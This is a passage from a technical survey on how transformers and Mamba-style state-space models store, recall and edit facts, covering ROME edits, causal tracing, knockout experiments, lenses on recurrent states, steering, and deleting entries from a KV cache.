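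The new key $k_*$ is the vector that enters $W$ at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the subject. To find the new value $v_*$, ROME searches for an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". It then replaces $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

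The added term is a column times a row, so it has rank one. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how large ordinary keys tend to be along each direction.

If $C$ is the identity and the key has length one, this update is the delta rule with a step size of one. So ROME makes the same kind of correction to a weight matrix that DeltaNet makes to its recurrent state, but ROME's correction stays in place for every later prompt.

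The earlier three-key example shows the effect of $C$. The delta rule changed the state from $(2, 5)$ to $(3.08, 6.44)$ so that the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ would return 7. Suppose ordinary text uses the first direction much more heavily, with $C = \mathrm{diag}(9,1)$. ROME's formula then gives about $(2.18, 7.12)$. The third key still returns 7 and the first key's value changes only slightly, but the error on the rarely used second key is larger than under the delta rule.

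Meng and colleagues evaluated edits on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. Generalisation applies the same test to rewordings of the prompt. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the model still assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the new one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three, so a low value on any of them lowers it. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL in per cent.

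| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the new answer to similar subjects, and limiting the weight changes made the edit fail on many rewordings of the prompt. ROME mostly avoided both problems. After it changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of a vaccine but still described Robert Millikan as a physicist.

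These scores leave out a lot. For example, an edit to "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change the model's answer when the prompt begins with Seattle and asks for its landmark. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists later tests of whether an edit carries over to related facts, and evidence that edits can succeed less often when the model answers natural questions in its own words or receives many edits in a row.

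ROME also changes only one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts in one pass, according to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026).

### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each fact, it compared how strongly tracing linked the fact to a layer with how well ROME worked at that layer.

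Tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, their correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it sounds. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from that one layer, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also found no relationship between tracing results and editing success when they used other editing methods and other measures of success. They then tried variants of the editing problem. In the one designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing did help to predict success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer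 by tracing.

Editing can work in layers that did not supply the old answer, possibly because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Tracing is used to find the layers that supply the old answer, but an edit only has to add a strong enough new answer before later layers read the subject's vector. Edits to many different layers can do this.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with attention heads. They trained small edits to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. Editing the 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but so did editing 16 heads chosen at random. When they edited single heads, five of the 24 they tried were just as effective. Truthfulness is a general tendency and may be easier to shift from many places than a single fact, but the result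 still undermines the inference that a successful edit shows where information is stored.

Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select a block of layers for each model, and finds that the peak in Qwen3 moves from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. Researchers who rely on tracing therefore have to repeat it after further training.

### From the subject to the answer

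Finding where a fact is stored does not explain how the model selects it from among the facts about a subject. The vector for "Beats Music", for example, has to support answers to questions about both its founders and its owner. Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied this selection in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J using attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023).

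One experiment blocked the last token's attention to the subject, in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. In the middle-to-upper layers, this reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in the prompt, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives the relation first and the subject later.

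Meanwhile, the model adds information to the subject's last token, a process Geva and colleagues call enrichment. To see what a vector contains, they applied the model's output step to it and read off the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". By the later layers, close to half of the top tokens were related to the subject. Switching off early MLPs reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

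The last token then extracts the requested attribute. In 68.2% of GPT-2's answers, the output of at least one attention layer already had the final answer as its top token. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's vector, so attention was not simply copying the top-ranked token. In 30.2% of these extractions, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights mapped the subject to the answer.

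Some factual knowledge is therefore stored in the attention weights, but most editing methods change only MLP output matrices. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) notes that mainstream editing research has hardly explored the knowledge stored in attention weights.

### A layer without an MLP

Mamba has no MLPs, so it is less obvious where it would store a fact. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8B, which has 64 layers, with Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size.

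A Mamba layer sends the residual vector along two paths. A matrix $W_a$ prepares the input to the short convolution and the recurrence, which together produce a vector $s$. A second matrix, $W_g$, produces a gate $g$. The layer multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and applies an output matrix:

$$o = W_o\,(s \otimes g)$$

Only the path through $s$ carries information between tokens.

Sen Sharma and colleagues patched activations for 400 facts. Instead of adding noise, they changed the subject, so that the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played" became one about Pelé, and then restored activations from the original run. In Mamba, as in transformers, restoring the residual vector recovered the original answer at the subject's last token in early-to-middle layers and at the end of the prompt in later layers. The shift between these positions was sharper in Mamba than in Pythia, with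 the subject's position mattering up to about layer 46 and hardly at all after that.

The individual components matched less well. The output of the recurrence had a strong effect only at the end of the prompt, much like attention. No component behaved like a transformer's MLP, which has a strong effect at the subject and little at the end. The gate came closest, but its effect was weak.

Restoring $o$ at the subject had more effect than restoring $s$ and $g$ separately would account for, so Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute an important role there to $W_o$. But $W_o$ is the same matrix in both runs, so restoring $o$ amounts to restoring $s$ and $g$ together. Since the layer multiplies $s$ and $g$, restoring both can easily have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. The result therefore does not show that $W_o$ contains the facts. Patching activations in this way shows when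 the fact becomes available, but it cannot determine how much each of the three matrices contributes.

### Three matrices that accept an edit

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested the matrices more directly by using ROME to edit $W_a$, $W_g$ and $W_o$ at each layer. They used the first 2,000 CounterFact examples and the same three measures as before. Edits to any of the three matrices achieved high overall scores over a range of early and middle layers.

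Editing $W_o$ gave the best results, generalising better than edits to $W_a$ or $W_g$, with competitive specificity. Edits to $W_a$ generalised poorly in the early layers, and edits to $W_g$ failed abruptly at some middle layers. For $W_g$ and $W_o$, scores fell after about layer 43. By then the model is already passing the subject's information to the end of the prompt, so it is probably too late to change the subject's vector. The paper plots its scores without printing the values, so the ranking of the matrices is clearer than the size of the differences.

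This result is useful for editing facts, because a method designed for MLPs works on Mamba, which has none. It is less informative about where Mamba stores a fact. Given what Hase and colleagues found, being able to edit a fact in three matrices doesn't mean that all three store it. The study also didn't test related facts or long series of edits.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also examined how the two models get from an enriched subject to an answer. For each relation, such as a country's capital, they tried to replace all the remaining computation with one linear formula,

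$$F(\mathbf{s}, r) \approx \beta J\mathbf{s} + b$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ is the subject's vector and $F$ is the result that the model computes from it for relation $r$. The matrix $J$ describes how small changes in $\mathbf{s}$ affect that result. They estimated $J$ and the offset $b$ from only five examples, and tuned the scale $\beta$ and the rank of $J$. If the formula works, a single matrix takes the vector for France to Paris and the vector for Japan to Tokyo.

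The method worked about equally well in both models, reproducing more than half of the answers for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. In both, it failed on relations with many possible answers.

### Cutting one connection in Mamba

Cutting a single connection between tokens, as Geva and colleagues did in transformers, is harder in Mamba. When Sen Sharma and colleagues subtracted an earlier token's term from the output of the recurrence, the model could often still use information from that token.

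The leak comes from the short convolution, which spans four tokens and so carries information about each token into the next three positions before the recurrence receives its input. In "Beats Music is owned by", if each word is one token, the filter at "by" reaches back to "Music". A nonlinear function after the convolution makes it hard to work out exactly what to subtract.

Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. This stops the leak in that layer, but it also blocks the token's information from every later position. If the answer gets worse, that information may normally reach the end of the prompt directly, or it may first be used at a token in between.

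They applied this to 700 facts, using windows of ten layers. Hiding the subject did damage in the early layers, where the model still has to combine the pieces of a name, and in layers 43 to 48, where it passes the subject on. Hiding only the subject's last token did the most damage around layers 20 and 21. Hiding the relation words in the early-to-middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 50%. The relation moves before the subject, an order similar to the one in transformers.

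### Mamba Knockout

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to cutting single connections by setting the implicit attention weight between two chosen tokens to zero. They did this in windows of nine layers in Mamba, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba. For Mamba-2, they had to rewrite the layer to compute these weights explicitly. They compared the results with GPT-2's on 672 facts that all the models recalled correctly.

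In every model, cutting the flow of information from the subject to the last token lowered the answer's probability most when done in the later middle layers, about 70% of the way through. In a 64-layer Mamba, that is around layer 45, within the range that Sen Sharma and colleagues found with a cruder method. Two further transformer families, Llama 3 and Mistral, also showed this pattern.

Other flows differed:

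- GPT-2 depended heavily on the first token of the prompt, whatever it was, and the SSMs did not.
- GPT-2's last token needed the relation words mainly in the very early layers. In the SSMs, cutting this connection had a significant effect only in the later layers.
- In Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, but not in Mamba-2, preventing the last token from reading its own entry in the final layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1.

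Endy and colleagues call the last result surprising and do not explain it, though in Mamba they traced it to the final layer. An intervention that makes a model almost certain of the right answer, however unsure it was before, may have pushed the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

The late use of relation words seems to conflict with the results of Sen Sharma and colleagues, who saw damage in earlier layers. The difference may arise because Sen Sharma and colleagues hid those words from all later tokens, including any that pass the relation on. The convolution may also matter. Endy and colleagues left it intact, and relation words are often right next to the end of the prompt, so information could still pass through the convolution and their method can miss a flow that exists. This casts more doubt on the missing early effect than on the drop they found for the subject,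 since information passing through the convolution would normally make a drop smaller.

Endy and colleagues also divided the channels of each layer by how quickly they forget, using the learned decay parameters. Removing the slowest third of channels from the flow between subject and last token did about as much damage as removing all of them, while removing the fastest third had almost no effect. This is expected, because a channel that forgets within a token or two cannot carry a name across a sentence. Researchers can therefore use the weights alone to decide which channels to examine first.

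### Does the kind of memory matter?

These experiments support the view that factual recall depends much less on the type of memory than retrieval from the prompt does. In both architectures, ordinary weight matrices hold the fact, the subject's vector gathers information over the early and middle layers, and the last token receives that information in the later layers. The architectures differ in how the information reaches the last token, with a transformer using the KV cache and Mamba using its recurrent state. Waleffe and colleagues' results also fit this view, because their SSMs matched a transformer on exam questions when the models no longer had to answer by picking a letter.

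The evidence comes from short prompts, where the subject is usually only a few words from the end. A recurrent state can easily hold one name over that distance. None of these studies tested a long document that mentions Beats Music once, followed by a question that refers to it only as "the company". They also mostly analysed facts the models already knew, so they compare how models recall a fact, not how many facts they have learned.

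Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that reading from left to right produces the shared pattern, since a model reading in that order cannot recognise the subject before the end of its name. Both of their models read this way, so their comparison cannot test the idea. A better test would use models that do not have to work from left to right, such as masked diffusion models, which fill in masked words. Editing may be harder in such models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that methods like ROME fit the new value to a single state of the context and rely on the model being in that state when it generates the answer, but a model that can fill in words in different orders may be in a different state.

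Much less is known about newer recurrent layers and hybrids. Searches of the arXiv preprint server for work since 2025 turn up no study that edits facts in the weights of a hybrid or of a model built on Gated DeltaNet. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) intervene on both memories of a hybrid in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, but they test what the model retains from its prompt. Many hybrids have MLPs, which ROME usually edits. Information about an edited subject could then reach the last token through the KV cache, the recurrent state or both, and an edit that works through one route might not work through the other.

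## Reading the contents of the recurrent state

Most of the evidence so far comes from changing something inside a model and observing how its answer changes. Patching a recurrent state can show that an answer depends on that state, but it doesn't reveal everything the state holds. To list the contents, researchers need a way to translate the state into words.

The logit lens is a simple way to read the residual stream. It applies the model's output step to a vector from a middle layer, as Geva and colleagues did with the vector for "Iron Man". This works fairly well because all layers add to the same stream, so middle and final vectors have roughly the same format. Each vector also belongs to a single token, even if it includes some context.

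The recurrent state mixes information from the whole text so far, and its numbers reach the residual stream only through the readout $C_t$, a gate and an output matrix. It is also much larger than the residual vector. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) lists the dimensions of an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 from Waleffe and colleagues' study. The residual vector has 4,096 numbers, while the state of a single layer has about a million (128 heads with 64 × 128 numbers each), and the model has 56 layers. Some researchers therefore train sparse dictionaries on the individual updates to the state rather than on the accumulated state.

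### A state with a known meaning

Some states need no translation, because their designers fixed the meaning of every number in advance. HiPPO, a forerunner of Mamba from 2020, follows a single varying signal, such as a sound wave, and maintains a polynomial that approximates its recent past. The state consists of the polynomial's coefficients. Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *HiPPO Zoo*, write the approximation and the update rule as

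$$f(t-\tau) \approx \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} s_n(t)\,P_n(\tau), \qquad \dot{\mathbf s}(t) = A\,\mathbf s(t) + \mathbf b\,f(t)$$

Here $f(t-\tau)$ is the signal a time $\tau$ ago, and the $P_n$ are fixed polynomials of increasing degree. The designer chooses a weighting that determines which parts of the past the approximation must match most closely, then calculates $A$ and $\mathbf b$ without any training.

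Suppose the state holds three numbers, the coefficients of the first three Legendre polynomials, $1$, $x$ and $(3x^2-1)/2$. It covers a fixed window, with $x$ running from −1 at the start to 1 at the present. A state of $(4, 2, -1)$ means that the signal averaged 4 and was rising, but that the rise was levelling off. The weighted sum of the polynomials is 1 at the start of the window, 4.5 in the middle and 5 now. Anyone can work this out from the state without seeing the signal. A short spike would hardly show, however, because three coefficients can only describe a smooth curve.

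Later SSMs were initialized with HiPPO's matrices but could change them during training, and the states of models like Mamba no longer have this meaning. Goffinet and colleagues tried to give HiPPO the newer models' abilities while keeping its state readable. In one version, a number $g(t)$ computed from the input and the current state multiplies the whole update, much like Mamba's step size. This is equivalent to running ordinary HiPPO on a clock that speeds up when something informative arrives, so a researcher can calculate how much of the memory goes to each moment. On a selective copying task, the plotted weights were large on the tokens to be copied and small on the filler, and the model copied without error.

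Another version stores key-value pairs as curves. Each key becomes an address between 0 and 1, and a write makes the smallest change to the coefficients that moves the curve to the new value at that address. This is the delta rule at full strength, using the polynomials' values at the address as the key. A plot of the curve before and after a write shows which neighbouring addresses the write disturbed. The model recalled every pair, while small models of other kinds stayed near 33%. But those included a transformer, and transformers handle such tasks easily when set up well.

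Keeping the state readable made the models worse at language modeling. On a small Wikipedia dataset, Mamba reached a perplexity of 5.54, compared with 6.80 for plain HiPPO with a small network on top, 7.52 for the version with the variable clock, and 20.41 for the version with stored curves.

### Asking for every key at once

Knowing how a layer uses its trained state can also make that state readable. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, show this for a simplified one-layer Mamba trained on associative recall. The model's state has no recognisable pattern when plotted as a grid. The researchers multiplied it on one side by the matrices that turn a token into a query, and on the other by those that turn the layer's output into scores for each word. This produces a table of every possible key against every possible value, in which the stored pairs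 stand out.

In the three-key example at the start, this means reading the state $(3.08, 6.44)$ with each of the three keys in turn. The method works because a query in a one-layer model depends only on the current token and perhaps its neighbour, so a researcher can list all the queries. In a deep model, the query also depends on what earlier layers have added to the residual vector, so the queries can't be listed this way.

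### Writing the text back out

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a passage's text from what a pretrained Mamba carries forward after processing it, which is the recurrent states and the last few inputs to the short convolutions. They loaded only these into a second copy of the model, trained as the decoder to write out the original passage. The first copy stayed frozen, so the states were those of an ordinary language model. They trained a separate decoder for each length from 4 to 256 tokens.

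For the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, the reconstruction scored 98.6 out of 100 for overlap with the original at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. Larger models generally did better.

The reconstructions omitted some kinds of token much more often than others. In news text of 256 tokens, the smallest model's reconstructions omitted 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of tokens in organisation names. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the figures were 22.7% and 12.3%. Numbers had the highest omission rate of any part of speech in both models.

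Scores also varied with the type of text. At 256 tokens, the smallest model scored 41.6 on maths problems and 69.7 on web pages. It scored 59.7 on tweets in African American Vernacular English and 65.3 on versions of the same tweets in Standard American English. It scored 0.5 on random sequences of number tokens.

When the models got a number wrong, they usually got most of its digits wrong, whereas SSMs in the phone book test often got several digits right. The difference may come from how the models split numbers into tokens. The Mamba models that Hossain and colleagues used often treat a number like 42 as one token, so one wrong token can make every digit wrong. The model in the phone book test read each digit separately.

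Hossain and colleagues link the losses to how rare a token was in training. In a sample of Mamba's training data, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, and each distinct determiner, such as "the", about 16,000 times. Mamba also lost more tokens from passages that it predicted less well.

But the decoder is itself a language model, so it can often predict "the" from the surrounding words even if the state has no trace of it, which it can't do for a number. Part of the difference between common and rare tokens may therefore come from the decoder's own predictions. The decoder may also fail to extract information that is in the state, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge.

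By the counting argument, 256 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry about 4,000 bits, which would fit in 125 32-bit numbers, so the near-zero score on random numbers does not mean that the state was full. Either Mamba did not write these tokens to its state in a recoverable form, or the decoder, trained on ordinary text, never learned to read them.

The results of a test with a single token repeated many times are ambiguous in the same way. The decoder output the right token more than 90% of the time, but for sequences longer than four tokens it kept repeating the token until it reached its limit of 300. The state may have stored which token it was but not how many times it was repeated, or the decoder may not have learned when to stop.

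The study is also unclear about which part of a passage is lost. According to the main text, the reconstructions omit early tokens up to six times as often as late ones, but the caption of the accompanying chart describes more errors at later positions.

### The Jacobian lens

A trained decoder always adds some knowledge of its own. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) instead uses the Jacobian lens, which derives the translation from the model's own computations. Gurnee and colleagues introduced this method for transformers in 2026.

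The lens is based on how a small change in a middle layer would affect the model's final layer. A Jacobian is a matrix that contains all these effects, one for each pair of input and output numbers. The effects differ from prompt to prompt, so Wang and Reid average them over 1,000 Wikipedia passages:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \sum_{u\ge t} z_u\Big]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $z_u$ is the final layer's vector at position $u$. The sum covers later positions because a concept may not affect the output until later in the text. The method reads a vector by multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's output step, which gives a ranking of words. The logit lens applies the output step without first multiplying by $J_\ell$.

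To extend the lens to recurrent layers, they take the derivative with respect to the state $s_t$. The state can affect the final layer through the layer's current output or through the next state, so its total effect $g_t$ follows a recurrence that runs backwards through the text:

$$g_t = r_t + g_{t+1}A_{t+1}$$

The term $r_t$ is the effect through the current output, and $A_{t+1}$ is the transition to the next state. The main version of the lens averages $g_t$, and a control version averages only $r_t$. In both versions, the translated state has the same format as a translated residual vector, so the two can be added.

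Wang and Reid tested the lens on prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept. To complete "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", for example, a model may first have to identify Seattle. They scored each lens by how highly it ranked the concept at its best layer. A score of 1 means the concept always ranked first, and a score of 0 means it never reached the top 100. The table shows the results for a Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters. The tuned lens is an older method that trains a separate translation for each layer.

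| Task | Residual, Jacobian lens | Residual, tuned lens | State, Jacobian lens | Residual and state combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.441 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Several languages | 0.362 | 0.446 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.036 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Correcting typos | 0.303 | 0.279 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

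The state gave better readings than the residual stream in all six tasks, and combining the two helped further in five. Part of the state's 0.335 lead on order of operations arises because the Jacobian lens does poorly on the residual stream there. The tuned lens scores 0.666 on the same residual stream vectors, which cuts the lead to 0.129. All the scores on poetry are close to zero.

Results for other Mamba models were similar but less uniform. The state did better on five of six tasks in Mamba-1 and the standard Mamba-3, and on four of six in a Mamba-3 variant with several reads and writes per token. For these counts, Wang and Reid used whichever version of the state lens scored higher on each task, which favours the state slightly.

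The state may do better partly because it covers more of the text. It has to carry whatever the model needs later, whereas a residual vector only has to contain what is useful at its own position. In the Space Needle prompt, Seattle shows up in both the state and the residual stream at the end of "Needle". In one middle layer, the state lens then ranks Seattle first at every remaining token. In the residual stream, Seattle drops out of the top 100 in every layer while the model reads "its northern border", then returns to first place at the end of the prompt.

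Another prompt, about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, showed the opposite pattern. "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end but never reached the state's top 100, although Mamba-2 correctly answered 5, the month's number. Wang and Reid selected both prompts as illustrations, so these examples do not show how common either pattern is.

### Eighty words and a missing cache

To measure how much earlier text stays readable, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted how many of the words already read were among the lens's top five in at least one layer, then averaged the counts over the last quarter of the list. The average was 7.5 words for the state of Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 5.9 for Mamba-3. It was 2.1 for the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer about the same size as the Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models.

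The lens was not applied to Pythia's KV cache, which stores keys and values for all 80 words. The residual vector at a comma contains only what attention has fetched for that position, so the figure of 2.1 is a poor measure of how much of the list Pythia retains.

The residual streams of Pythia and Mamba can be compared directly. Wang and Reid give an upper limit for Mamba's residual stream and state together. Subtracting the state's count leaves about 0.8 words for the residual stream in Mamba-1 and 0.5 in Mamba-2. By this measure, Pythia's residual stream shows more of the list than Mamba's.

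The counts also depend on how many layers the researchers examine. Extending the lens from a small selection of layers to 63 raised Mamba-1's count from 0.3 to 7.5, and extending it from 23 layers to 63 raised Mamba-2's from 3.1 to 6.7. Mamba-3 has a state lens for only 23 layers, so its lower count is not evidence that it remembers less. No model had to recite the list. A different way of counting found almost 19 words in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

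### Making a model name a concept

The lens also gives each word a direction in the state, which a researcher can use for editing. Suppose a prompt asks for a country and the model is about to answer "Canada". Let $a$ be the direction for Canada and $b$ the direction for Brazil, both of length one. Wang and Reid change a residual vector or state $x$ to

$$x' = x + |x\cdot a|\,(b-a)$$

This removes some of the Canada direction and adds the same amount of the Brazil direction. Without the absolute value, the edit would push the model away from Brazil whenever $x\cdot a$ is negative. The method, called sign-guarded steering, applies this edit at every prompt token throughout the middle half of the layers.

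In the first test, an edit succeeded if it moved the new word from outside the model's top ten into its top five. The second test used two-step questions. If the unstated answer to the first step is Einstein and the question asks for his first name, changing Einstein to Newton should change the final answer to "Isaac".

| Model and test | Residual only | State only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, new word in top five | 291 of 335 | 258 of 335 | 333 of 335 |
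| Mamba-2, new two-step answer | 12 of 90 | 2 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3, new word in top five | 713 of 728 | 662 of 728 | 677 of 728 |
| Mamba-3, new two-step answer | 0 of 90 | 16 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

The edits reliably got a word into the output. Both the direction and the size of the edits mattered. Random or reversed edits of the same size to Mamba-2's state never succeeded. When Wang and Reid kept the state edits to a small fixed size, successes fell from 258 to 49, although the new word still moved up the ranking in almost every trial.

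The same edits seldom redirected the answer to a two-step question, and the model often output the new concept itself. For the Einstein question, all four recurrent and hybrid models answered "Newton" when both memories were edited. On Mamba-3, editing the state alone succeeded in 16 cases, but editing both memories succeeded in none, possibly because the model then output the new concept in 74 of 90 cases. An older version of the edit, without the absolute value, redirected 12 of 90 answers when applied to Mamba-3's state, or 19 of 90 when the directions came from the control version of the lens.

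The models' weakness at the task is part of the problem. Mamba-3 answered 27 of the 90 original questions correctly, so it may not have known many of the answers the edits were meant to produce. Editing worked no better in Pythia, a transformer, where no method succeeded on more than 9 of 90 questions, so the difficulty is not specific to recurrent memory.

A researcher who tries only one way of editing the state could also wrongly conclude that the edited directions have no effect on the output. The method from the earlier work on transformers, which swaps the amounts of the two directions, succeeded in 1 of 335 trials on Mamba-2's state. Sign-guarded steering succeeded in 258 of the same trials.

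### Readable and used

A model may not normally rely on a direction in its state, even if editing the state along that direction changes the output. To test for such reliance, Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the most readable directions from Mamba-2's state at each token, in all 33 middle layers. All 37 answers that had been correct stayed correct, whereas the same kind of removal from the residual stream left only 22 correct.

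So the concepts that were easiest to read from the state were not necessary for these answers, at least not in that form. The model may hold the same information in other directions, or it may already have written the necessary information to the residual stream. The lens finds directions that affect the output on average over many texts, but the model may use different ones on a particular prompt.

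Yarden and colleagues found a clearer link between a state's contents and a model's behavior. They reused the version of Waleffe and colleagues' phone book test that names the person before the list, and put the word "target" in front of that person's entry. This more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2's accuracy on long phone books.

They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, to read the answer from the state. The probes chose among 20 professions, which replaced the phone numbers in this experiment. With the extra word, the probes did better and succeeded from earlier layers onwards. The state therefore contained more of the answer in the setting where the model did better. A probe with a million inputs may still rely on patterns the model never uses, and Yarden and colleagues treat this result only as a correlation.

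To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the step sizes, the gates that control how strongly each token enters the state. They ran the model on the list with the extra word (marked) and without it (unmarked), and copied the gate values for the ten digits of the right phone number from one run to the other. With the gates from the marked list, the model did almost as well on the unmarked list as it had on the marked one. The reverse swap lowered its accuracy on the marked list to the unmarked level. Scaling up the gates for those ten digits brought accuracy close to 100%, which means the state had room for the number and later layers could use it.

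Without the extra word, the model has to infer which entry matters. Probes on the residual stream could identify the right entry after about ten layers, but the gates did not reflect the difference until several layers later. Many of the layers where better gates would have helped most come before this change in the gates. In those layers, the residual vector already distinguishes the requested entry, but the gate still lets it into the state much like any other.

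## Editing what the model holds about its prompt

Yarden and colleagues scaled up the gates for a phone number to change what the model stored while it was reading. Often, the model has already read the text when an edit is needed. A user may ask an assistant to forget a locker number from earlier in the conversation, or an operator may want to correct it. Rerunning the whole text is slow. Editing the stored memory directly is an alternative, but it works quite differently in a KV cache and in a recurrent state.

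### Deleting an entry from the KV cache

Within a single attention head, deletion is simple arithmetic. If token $j$'s key and value are removed, the query still has the same dot product with every other key, and only the sum in the softmax's denominator shrinks. As *PeekKV* (2026) shows, every remaining weight then grows by the same factor, $1/(1-a_j)$, where $a_j$ is the weight that token $j$ had before. The head's output changes from $o$ to

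$$o' = \frac{o - a_j v_j}{1-a_j}$$

*Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) uses this formula to find entries that a server can drop to save memory.

In the three-key example, a query for the first key returned 2.09 instead of 2 because the third entry, with value 7, took 1.8% of the weight. Deleting the third entry brings the result to 2.000, which is what the head would have returned if the third token had never been in the prompt. Replacing a value is just as easy. Changing the third value from 7 to 1 lowers the result of a query for the third key from 6.69 to 1.49, but lowers the result for the first key only from 2.09 to 1.98.

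*Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) notes that the formula is exact only if the layer's queries, keys and values stay the same. In a deep model, many of them would have been different without the deleted token.

### What later entries have absorbed

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) points out that a token's cached key and value at each layer are fixed functions of its residual vector at that layer. Suppose the locker number is at token 57, and token 60 reads it in layer 10. The residual vector at token 60 then contains information about the number, and its keys and values in all later layers may too, so emptying slot 57 does not change those keys and values.

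Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *KV-Repurpose*, tested how much can survive this way. They gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight transformer, a prompt that began "My name is" and a surname, followed by a document. They kept only the cache entries from the document onwards and added a question asking for the name. For 35 of 100 surnames, the model gave the right name in at least one of three attempts. It never did so when the original prompt contained no name.

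The test shows that deleting an item's own entries can leave the item recoverable, but it may overstate the risk for ordinary documents. In the prompt as printed, the part that Ikeda and colleagues kept ends with a request to say the name, which makes the model more likely to retrieve the name while processing the tokens there.

The information that later tokens absorb from earlier ones is often useful. Ikeda and colleagues also processed several documents separately and joined their cache entries, so that no document's entries contained anything from the others. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining documents, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.60, and on the similar 2WikiMultihopQA it fell from 0.80 to 0.50. Scores on questions about a single document did not fall. Wrong positions cannot explain the drop, because the system rotates each stored key to its new position.

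Skipping this correction to the positions can lower accuracy. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), Qwen3-8B correctly answered 84.0% of 200 HotpotQA questions after reading everything in one pass. With caches built in parts, it answered 84.5% correctly when the positions were right and 78.0% when they were wrong. Ikeda and colleagues found a worse result than this for joined caches with correct positions, so the loss in accuracy from joining caches seems to depend on the model, the material and how the parts are built.

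To remove an item completely, an editor has to cut the cache back to the token just before it and reprocess the text that came after it.

### Subtracting a write from the state

A recurrent state doesn't store items in separate slots, so an editor has to remove an item by subtracting what it contributed. In the three-key example under the delta rule, the third token added $(1.08, 1.44)$ to the state, moving it from $(2, 5)$ to $(3.08, 6.44)$. Subtracting the same amount right away restores $(2, 5)$.

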